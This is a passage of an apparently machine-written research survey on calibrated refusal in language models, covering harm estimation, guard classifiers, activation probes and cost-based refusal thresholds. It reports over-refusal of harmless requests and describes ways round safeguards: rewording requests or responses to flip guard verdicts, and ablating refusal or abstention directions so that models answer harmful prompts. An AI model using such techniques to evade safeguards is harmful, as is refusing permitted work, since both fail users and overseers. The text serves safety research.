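# Calibrated abstention as a basis for refusing harmful requests under adversarial inputs

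## Refusal, abstention and uncertainty about harm

Developers train AI language models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often add separate classifiers that block requests the model might have answered. Both safeguards need a way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A system using calibrated refusal would estimate the probability that an answer would lead to harm, and decline when that probability is too high. The estimate is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the requests scored at 10% is harmful. The main difficulty is that some people word their requests to get past the check.

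A chemistry student, a workplace safety officer and somebody who wants to poison a relative could all ask, in the same words, which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A system could decide whether to answer by comparing the question with requests that its developers have already marked as harmful. Many of those requests also concern making a toxic gas, so the system may well decline.

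The other way is to estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, does this for almost exactly the same question by imagining 1,000 different users sending it. Most are probably curious or careful. The facts are easy to find elsewhere, useful for staying safe, and of little help to someone with bad intentions, so Claude can probably explain which chemicals to keep apart. Anthropic considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use the help to hurt others. It considers other tasks fine even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

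The document also considers factors other than expected harm. If a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, Claude should hesitate even if the information is available elsewhere, partly because giving it freely would be out of character. The wording of the request matters both as evidence about the user and in itself.

Whether a model refuses can depend too much on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave two prompts to o3, an OpenAI model trained either to comply or to refuse. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was a little blunter. This looks like matching on surface features, but one pair of prompts cannot prove it, since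 a system that estimated harm and applied a cut-off would also treat some similar prompts differently. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on 115 ambiguous requests, each written in five wordings meant to have the same meaning. On average, all five responses were safe for 53% of the requests and unsafe for 21%. For another 25%, safety changed with the wording, which is a large share given that these changes should barely affect an estimate of harm.

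### Two reasons for not answering

A model can decline because an answer could cause harm, which is a safety refusal, or because its answer would be unreliable, which is epistemic abstention. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, adding that safety refusal applies even when the model is able to comply. A model that learns more chemistry has less reason to abstain from chemistry questions but more reason to refuse a request for help making a nerve agent, because that help would now work. Lim and colleagues found only partial overlap between the two behaviours' internal representations in three model families, yet an intervention on one also affected the other.

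Much of the literature puts both under one name. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and count refusals over potential harm among its forms. Their framework scores a query $x$ and a draft response $y$ on three scales from 0 to 1. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paraphrases these as three questions: whether the query is answerable ($a$), whether the model can answer it ($c$, for confidence), and whether it should ($h$, for human values). A refusal function combines them:

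$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any of } a, c, h \text{ is } 0\\ 0 & \text{if all of them are } 1\\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here 1 means the system declines, 0 means it answers, and $M$ is the rule the designer chooses for the cases in between.

This is a reasonable way to organize a literature, since the user gets no answer either way. But $h$ measures how well a request fits human values, and the formula has no separate term for how reliable that measurement is. A value of 0.5 could come from a classifier that has seen thousands of similar requests and rates them as moderately risky, or from one that has seen nothing similar, in which case the request might be innocent or terrible. The confidence term does not capture this difference, because it concerns whether the answer is correct, and a model can be very confident in a correct recipe for poison. Wen and colleagues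 note that fit with human values is difficult to express as model confidence.

When a classifier is unsure whether a request is harmful, the system must still decide whether to refuse it. *CorrectGuard* (2026) examines guard models, which are separate classifiers that judge prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An additional model estimates the probability that the guard's verdict is correct, and the system accepts the verdict only if that probability reaches a threshold. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a classifier can withhold its verdict on inputs where it is unsure. With a tolerance of 10% errors among accepted verdicts, the system accepted about 36% of verdicts from a guard called Qwen3Guard. The other 64% of cases still need a decision. Refusing them all would block many harmless users, while answering them all would give an answer to anyone who confused the guard.

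A model can also give a response that falls between a full answer and a refusal. Yuan and colleagues propose training on "safe-completions", where the reward for a response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. For the household chemicals, a model could say only what never to mix. This makes the decision depend less on guessing the asker's intent, but a person or system must still judge whether the output would help someone do harm. Vague answers don't remove the need for that judgement. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models answered ambiguous requests in general terms but stayed on the risky topic, 58% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The figure was 19% when models first recast the request as a safer task.

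### Where uncertainty about harm comes from

The most obvious source of uncertainty is the user's unknown intent. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true probabilities are known, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing them. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a practical test: more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose that three in every 1,000 people who ask the household chemicals question intend to hurt someone. A system that receives only the question can do no better than estimate a 0.3% chance of harmful intent, and more training data will not help it identify those three people.

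More information about the asker might reduce the uncertainty about harm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that reducible and irreducible uncertainty can only be clearly separated within a particular model of the problem, and that what is irreducible in one model can be reducible in another. A verified hospital account, for example, would change the estimated likelihood of harm. A user's claim to be a nurse is much weaker evidence, because a poisoner can make the same claim. Anthropic accepts that Claude usually cannot verify such claims, but still lets them raise or lower Claude's estimate of how likely a harmful purpose is.

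People also disagree about what counts as harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm, roughly where a refusal threshold would have to fall. The disagreement was partly systematic. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. These traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts, but a larger panel would not average their influence away.

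Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace such disagreement to raters who misunderstand the task, policies with ambiguous wording, and real differences in values. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. The usual practice of taking a majority vote mixes these causes. This matters for calibration because only a misunderstanding is an error in the ordinary sense. If 30% of careful raters object to an answer on principle, a score of 30% may match the raters' judgments perfectly without measuring the chance that anyone gets hurt.

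The third source of uncertainty is input unlike the classifier's training data. The chemicals question in plain English resembles many training examples, but the same question in a rarely written language, or deep inside a long technical document, may not. This uncertainty is epistemic, and further training examples can reduce it. All three sources can produce the same harm score, although they call for different responses. If the input is unfamiliar, the right response is to gather data or consult a better judge. More training data cannot resolve a disagreement over values, so someone with authority has to settle the policy.

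### Classifiers and the people who try to defeat them

Besides guard models, developers use activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the protected model has already done most of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect misuse for cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has put into its Gemini models. Existing designs had trouble when inputs went from short to long, so the team built new ones. This change in length is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to set up a system and those it meets in use. Distribution shift can happen without an adversary, as when ordinary users paste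 in longer documents than the developers had in their test set.

Other shifts are deliberate. A jailbreak is an input written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. An encoded input is a request rewritten in a cipher, character code or other form that hides its meaning from a plain reading. An adaptive attacker changes their inputs in response to the defence, so a good result against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks shows little about how a classifier will do against such an attacker. Kramár and colleagues therefore included adaptive red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and revise their attempts as they go, in their tests.

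### Four premises

The case for calibrated refusal depends on four premises:

1. People can label harm well enough for it to have a probability.
2. A threshold on a calibrated probability gives the right trade-off between preventing harm and helping users.
3. Calibration that developers measure beforehand holds in use.
4. The score stays informative when people choose their inputs to defeat it.

Premise 1 is unclear about which event the probability describes. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of prompts are labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of prompt-response pairs (1,535 of 41,944) are labeled harmful. Most of the gap comes from malicious prompts that received safe responses. A score that is well calibrated for one label could be badly calibrated for the other, and neither label records whether anyone was harmed.

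Even with the event fixed, the labels are unreliable. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, found that raters disagreed on 27% of responses when they had to call each one harmful or safe. When rating prompts, they put categories of harm in almost the same order but gave quite different absolute ratings. This is a particular problem for calibration, because such labels can support discrimination, which is how well a score ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, but don't determine what score a given input should get. Ambiguous requests are the hardest here too. Human raters in a study by Uppaal and colleagues differed about twice as much on the severity of responses to ambiguous requests as on responses to clearly benign or clearly malicious ones.

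Automated labels save effort but do not remove the problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains its probes on labels from a language model judge and excludes unlabelled passages from both training and evaluation, so its measured accuracy covers only the passages the judge labelled. Premise 1 seems safe to assume for flagrant requests but doubtful for borderline ones, where a precise probability would be most useful.

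Premise 2 is about values as much as statistics. Anthropic's one-in-a-million case implies that the threshold for refusing must fall as the possible harm grows, so a single threshold for all topics cannot be right. Refusing also has downsides, including for the safety officer.

Premises 3 and 4 can fail separately. Calibration is an average over a population of requests, so it can break when the population changes, even without an attack. Conformal methods can bound error rates for any score function, but they still assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information. Calibration also does not guarantee premise 4. In the data where 3.7% of pairs were harmful, a score of 3.7% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to block. An attacker who can make harmful requests look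 like ordinary ones pushes a score towards being similarly uninformative.

Testing premise 4 also depends on premise 1, because somebody has to label the attacks. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a popular safety dataset, and their labels matched the originals for 72.5% of prompts. The annotators changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. A classifier trained or tested on the original labels would be marked correct for allowing many of those disguised requests.

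## What current refusals respond to

Estimating harm would improve on current refusals only if those refusals respond to something other than harm. Critics usually describe them as pattern matching, meaning that a model has learned which words and phrasings went with refusals in training and declines whatever looks similar. Such a model would often treat two requests with the same meaning differently because their wording differs, and it would also treat a harmless request like a dangerous one because they share words.

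A single decision that changes when a request is reworded is weak evidence that refusals respond to wording rather than harm, because the two scores may fall just either side of the cut-off. Stronger evidence would be decisions that change even though the original score was far from the cut-off, or even though every version of the request would get the same harmful answer if the model complied. Evidence against the claim would be something inside the model that tracks harm regardless of wording and affects what the model does.

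### Rewording requests

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones. They took 2,000 prompts from existing collections and generated five rewordings of each, using automatic checks to keep the meaning close and the content harmless. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

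They also checked whether each refusal clashed with the model's other decisions. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and scored how much the refused prompt differed from them in the meaning of its tokens (the word fragments a model reads), in how well the model predicted each token, and in how improbable the whole text was under the model. A refusal counts as confused if its average score is at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

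That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and a cut-off at 0.75 turns this modest difference into a hundredfold difference in rates. The measure also doesn't count reversals directly, since the five similar prompts can come from anywhere in the collection and need not be rewordings of the same request. Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral's refusals of risky-looking prompts were more consistent (28% confused) than its refusals of some close, safe paraphrases (59%). But its refusals of safe paraphrases that shared few words with the original were 27% confused, so shared vocabulary explains the difference better than risk does. The study does establish that models with the same rate of false refusals can differ considerably in how they separate the prompts they refuse from those they answer.

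Harmful requests give a cleaner test, because one can check whether the answer to each wording is harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared three wordings of the same 647 requests. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, answered 52.6% of them in indirect wording, 11.0% in a plainer version and 1.9% in blunt wording. An indirect request might be a milder one, so two graders judged the answers against the original request. Among the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, both graders found at least one harmful answer for 86%. Blunt wording may be evidence about the asker, but it can hardly justify a 28-fold difference in the answer rate when the answers are so often harmful.

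Single words explain only part of this. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced individual words in harmful prompts that five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model had refused. The refusal rate fell by about 20 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 8 points for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the models still refused most of the prompts. The larger models seemed to depend less on particular words, but on a second set of prompts the drop was 16 to 24 points and was no smaller for larger models.

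Training on stock refusal phrases may contribute to the refusal of harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the usual statement of refusal, complied more often with harmless requests that looked harmful.

Stability under paraphrase does not show that a model's refusals respond to the right risk, either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when the prompt stated a legal role such as lawyer, even when the statement was reworded. Those refusals respond to the statement's meaning, but apparently to the wrong risk.

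### Rewording what a guard model reads

Guard models have a similar weakness. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six of them, two each from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They used a language model to reword the responses that the guards judge, leaving the users' requests unchanged, and to discard any rewording it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard gives a response a safety score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold between unsafe and safe. A response counts as flipped if at least one rewording scores on the other side of the threshold from the original.

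When the original score was 0.75 or higher, fewer than 1% of responses flipped. For scores between 0.25 and 0.75, the rate was 24% to 83%, depending on the guard. This is less worrying because small changes in score are most likely to cause a flip in that range. But 36% to 75% of responses with scores of 0.25 or lower also flipped. The guards had confidently classified these responses as unsafe, so closeness to the cut-off does not explain the flips.

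These numbers probably overstate the problem. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in the confidently unsafe group, and because a single flip is enough to count a set, the measure rises with the number of rewordings. The filter was also imperfect. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of those it accepted were rated nearly equivalent by people, although a stricter confidence threshold raised that figure. One example pair is "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" (scored 0.98) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" (0.41). The second sentence implies that the conversation was unsafe, so a reader might reasonably score it differently too.

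Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all rewordings of a response nearly the same score. The average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, by up to 40%, although they had not trained the guards to reduce it. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, so 0 is perfect.

They infer that calibration and consistency support each other, partly because temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, also reduced flips. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make it more or less confident. It cut flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. But it never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change any verdict. The flip rate in the ambiguous group must have fallen because different responses now counted as ambiguous. Recalibrating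 a guard this way makes its probabilities more accurate, but its decisions still depend on wording as much as before.

The consistency training changed verdicts and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark for five of the six guards. It carried over less well to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, where flips among confidently safe responses went up for three guards and down for the other three.

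### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Experiments on models' internal activations suggest that models represent harm to some degree, although the evidence from paraphrases alone would fit a model that has learned to refuse without representing harm at all.

At each token, a model's activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers record the point for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and take the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. This arrow is a direction in activation space:

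$$v=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $B$ is the set of benign ones. While the model runs, researchers can add a multiple of $v$ to its activations (steering) or remove their component along $v$ (ablation). If this changes the model's behaviour, the direction influences that behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

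*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to find one direction that largely controlled refusal. Ablating it made chat models answer harmful requests they otherwise refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* later tested 14 languages and found that a direction extracted from English prompts controlled refusals in the other languages almost as well, which a list of English trigger words could not do.

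This direction could represent harmfulness or refusal, because the models refused the same harmful prompts that were used to find it. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they resembled those for requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

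Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell the two apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

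The second half of that result is ambiguous, because a push towards refusal would also produce the word "No". A reader of the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that replying "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. Later work only partly supported the first half. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in one Qwen model. In a Llama model, it reversed 23% at first but none in a better-controlled test. The same study found that refusals depended on harm specifically in two of four models, and on moral content more broadly in a third.

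Even so, the basic separation has reappeared in newer models, including one trained to reason before it answers. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Something similar happens with unanswerable questions. According to *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 97.4% accuracy, yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

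This gap is encouraging for calibrated refusal because a developer could base decisions on the harm signal instead of the model's tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues did this with a classifier called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harm and refusal directions.

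A harmfulness direction comes from the difference between two groups of examples, so it shows at most that one request looks more harmful than another. It doesn't give a probability of harm, because it contains no information about how many people who send a request mean harm. A probe built on it might also still react to isolated technical terms. Of the four premises, this evidence supports discrimination but not yet calibration.

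### Abstaining and refusing

If refusal has its own direction, uncertainty about an answer might have one too, and the two might interact. Lim and colleagues tested this with three kinds of question that a model should decline to answer: questions about a passage that lacks the necessary evidence, mathematical problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. For each kind they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They scaled the three resulting directions to length 1, written $\hat\Delta_1,\hat\Delta_2,\hat\Delta_3$, and looked for the single direction closest to all of them:

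$$v_{\text{abs}}=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\;\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(\hat\Delta_k\cdot v\right)^2$$

In a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes in a set of vectors, the shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of the three directions' combined squared length. Three directions at right angles would have given 33%, so the kinds of unanswerability have a good deal in common but are not the same.

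The shared direction also controlled behaviour. When Lim and colleagues added it to three models, the models abstained on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously attempted from the same datasets. They also abstained on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a dataset not used in the extraction. Adding a random direction of equal strength never produced more than 13% abstention. Subtracting the shared direction made the models answer most of the unanswerable questions.

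Lim and colleagues next extracted a safety-refusal direction from harmful and benign prompts. Its cosine similarity with the abstention direction ranged from 0.25 in Llama to 0.68 in Gemma, and the two directions produced different kinds of response. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person with the abstention direction added, and that it couldn't provide information on that with the refusal direction added.

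The most important test used 100 held-out harmful prompts. Subtracting the abstention direction, which was extracted only from harmless questions, raised the share of these prompts that the models did not refuse from nearly zero to between 0.72 and 1.00.

| Share of 100 harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not refused, no steering | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
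| Not refused, random direction subtracted | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Not refused, abstention direction subtracted | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Not refused, same but without the overlap with refusal | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Harmful response, abstention direction subtracted | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

The fourth row shows the results when Lim and colleagues first removed the part of the abstention direction that points along the refusal direction. The figures fell by roughly half in Qwen and Gemma and hardly at all in Llama, the model with the smallest overlap. They should have returned to nearly zero if overlap were the whole explanation. When Qwen did not refuse, it often treated the request as a harmless one, so only half of its non-refusals were harmful.

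Adding the abstention direction also made the models hold back on casual greetings, where abstaining makes no sense, so the direction may reflect a general tendency to withhold answers more than uncertainty. The evidence is limited because the models were small and the control used a single random direction per model. The intervention requires direct access to the models' activations, which ordinary users of a hosted model don't have.

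Other studies disagree about how close the two behaviours are. Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap in the same Llama model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across layers and a maximum of 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while epistemic abstention went from 82% to 88%, which is within the margin of error. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models with the safety direction ablated still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that had problems unrelated to safety, such as being incomplete or unsupported.

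Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap. They built 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and template. Each set contains a prompt asking about something the model cannot know, a prompt asking for something it should not provide, and an answerable counterpart to each. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

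The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined both problem prompts and answered both counterparts, so each of their directions includes the act of declining. A direction computed only by contrasting answerable with unanswerable questions may instead capture the kind of question, particularly if the model often fails to abstain. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used pairs of prompts that share a template. They found that directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests each affected the other two behaviours, while directions from unmatched datasets had weaker effects. Their main model was a reasoning model, a type that Lim and colleagues had not covered.

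Probes trained on refusals of harmful requests seem to transfer better to unknowable questions than the reverse. Son and colleagues trained probes to tell refused harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, and these probes also separated unknowable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on unknowable and answerable questions separated harmful requests from harmless ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of refusal looked most different in the last layers, where refusals of unknowable questions moved towards words about available information and refusals of harmful requests moved towards words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds.

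Aaliyan's result and that of Lim and colleagues can both be true. Aaliyan removed the safety direction and checked abstention, while Lim and colleagues pushed against the abstention direction and checked safety. Pushing is the stronger intervention, since it can drive activations past zero to the opposite side. The studies suggest that epistemic abstention and safety refusal are distinct but not independent. A developer who makes a model less hesitant about trivia should therefore test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. A model's general reluctance to answer is also a poor measure of harm, because some of that reluctance comes from not knowing the answer.

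### Predicting one's own refusals

Researchers can also study refusals without access to activations by asking a model to predict them. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and Gondil compared its response with its prediction.

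| Model | Accuracy of predictions | ECE | Accuracy where the model usually complied | Accuracy where it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Every model was less accurate on these requests. Each request had three wordings, so a model that made the same prediction for all three would be right about two thirds of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, so they must have predicted some of the effects of wording. GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well as that or worse.

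With three wordings per request, the refusal rate can normally be only 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so few requests could fall between 40% and 60% whatever the models did. Gondil's finding that almost none did is therefore little evidence for its suggestion that true ambiguity is rare. The number of requests with mixed outcomes is a better indication. It was 75 of 300 for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for the Claude models and 18 for Llama.

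Llama's results show why calibration and discrimination should be measured separately. Llama was about as good as the Claude models at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer, on a measure that ignores any general lean towards one answer. But it predicted refusal far too often, so its confidence was misleading. When Gondil kept only the highest-confidence predictions, Sonnet 4.5's were right 98.3% of the time and covered 85% of cases. Llama's were right 76.3% of the time, which is below its accuracy on all cases. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence, so sending only its low-confidence cases to a person would miss most of its errors.

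An ECE of 0.017 is very good, but it measures how well Sonnet 4.5 predicts its own refusals. A model that refused every request containing the word "poison" and answered everything else could predict its refusals perfectly, with an ECE of zero. It would still turn away a safety officer who used the word and help anyone who chose a different one. Testing calibration about harm would require comparing a model's harm scores with labels of harm. The models in Gondil's study rated the harm of each request from 1 to 5, but the study checked their predictions only against their own behaviour.

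## Refusing when the expected cost of harm is too high

A harm score can guide refusals only once somebody has decided how high it must be. Decision theory sets this level by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of answering a harmful request, and $R$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, answering has an expected cost of $pH$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)R$. Refusing is cheaper when

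$$pH>(1-p)R,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{R}{R+H}.$$

If answering a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse when the probability that the request is harmful is above 50%. If answering is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so neither mistake needs an absolute value. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and points out that a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

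In Elkan's example, a bank's threshold for refusing a payment depends on the payment's size. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The threshold levels off near 2% because larger payments also earn more when they are legitimate. Dangerous knowledge can work the same way, because it may be as useful to a toxicologist as it is to a poisoner.

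The rule lets us convert policy statements into ratios of $H$ to $R$. Anthropic's one-in-a-million standard for the most dangerous tasks implies that $H$ is about a million times $R$. For tasks that are fine to help with even if most users mean harm, the threshold must be above 50%, so $H$ is smaller than $R$.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, an easy mistake to make here. $H$ is the extra cost of answering a harmful request instead of refusing it, so it excludes damage the user would have done anyway. If a poisoner could find the same facts in any library, $H$ is small even if the poisoning is terrible.

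### Passing a request on

In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow gave classifiers a third choice, the reject option, which means withholding a verdict at a fixed cost. (It is the verdict that the classifier rejects, not the request.) Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the resulting rule: abstain when the expected loss from the best available verdict is greater than the cost of abstaining. For a system that handles requests, abstaining could mean escalation, which is passing the case to a stronger model or a person. If this costs $C$, the cheapest choice is

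$$\begin{cases}\text{answer} & \text{if } p<C/H\\ \text{pass on} & \text{if } C/H\le p\le 1-C/R\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } p>1-C/R.\end{cases}$$

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives these thresholds for unequal error costs and the condition for a middle region to exist, $C<HR/(H+R)$.

If $R=1$, $H=99$ and $C=0.1$, a review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal. The system should answer when the probability that a request is harmful is below about 0.1%, refuse when it is above 90%, and send everything in between for review. Without review, it would refuse everything above 1%. Review therefore replaces most refusals and also covers some requests that the system would otherwise have answered. If a review cost 0.99 or more, it would never be worthwhile.

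$C$ has to include the delay, the loss of privacy if a person reads the conversation, and the reviewer's own mistakes. If an attacker can fool the reviewer too, $C$ is higher than it looks. Reviewers also have limited time. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper also solved the version of the problem with a cap on the share of cases a classifier may pass on. Franc and colleagues prove that assigning a loss to abstaining, capping the error rate among accepted verdicts, and fixing the minimum share of cases that get a verdict all lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts the verdicts with the lowest expected loss, up to some cut-off. A developer who hires a fixed number of reviewers has therefore implicitly assigned a loss to review.

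The rule does not need an exact probability for every request. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the region a case falls in matters. In the example, confusing 20% with 60% does no damage because the system refuses both requests, but confusing 0.05% with 0.5% changes the decision. Differences that small are also the hardest to measure.

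### Calibration and discrimination

Using a threshold derived from costs requires scores that mean what they appear to mean. If $S$ is the score and $Y$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, the score is calibrated when $P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s$ for every value $s$ that it takes. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this by sorting $N$ scored requests into bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\bigr|$$

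Here $n_b$ is the number of requests in bin $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share of those requests that are harmful, and $\bar s_b$ is the average score of all requests in the bin.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, $\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-y_i)^2$. Lower is better, and the Brier score rises when either calibration or discrimination gets worse.

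Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that $H$ is four times $R$, so the threshold is 20%. The table compares three ways of scoring these requests. Its last column gives the total cost of the resulting decisions, in units of $R$.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 400 |
| 60% for every harmful request, 50% for every harmless one | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.241 | 900 |
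| 55% for 100 requests (55 harmful), 5% for the other 900 (45 harmful) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.068 | 225 |

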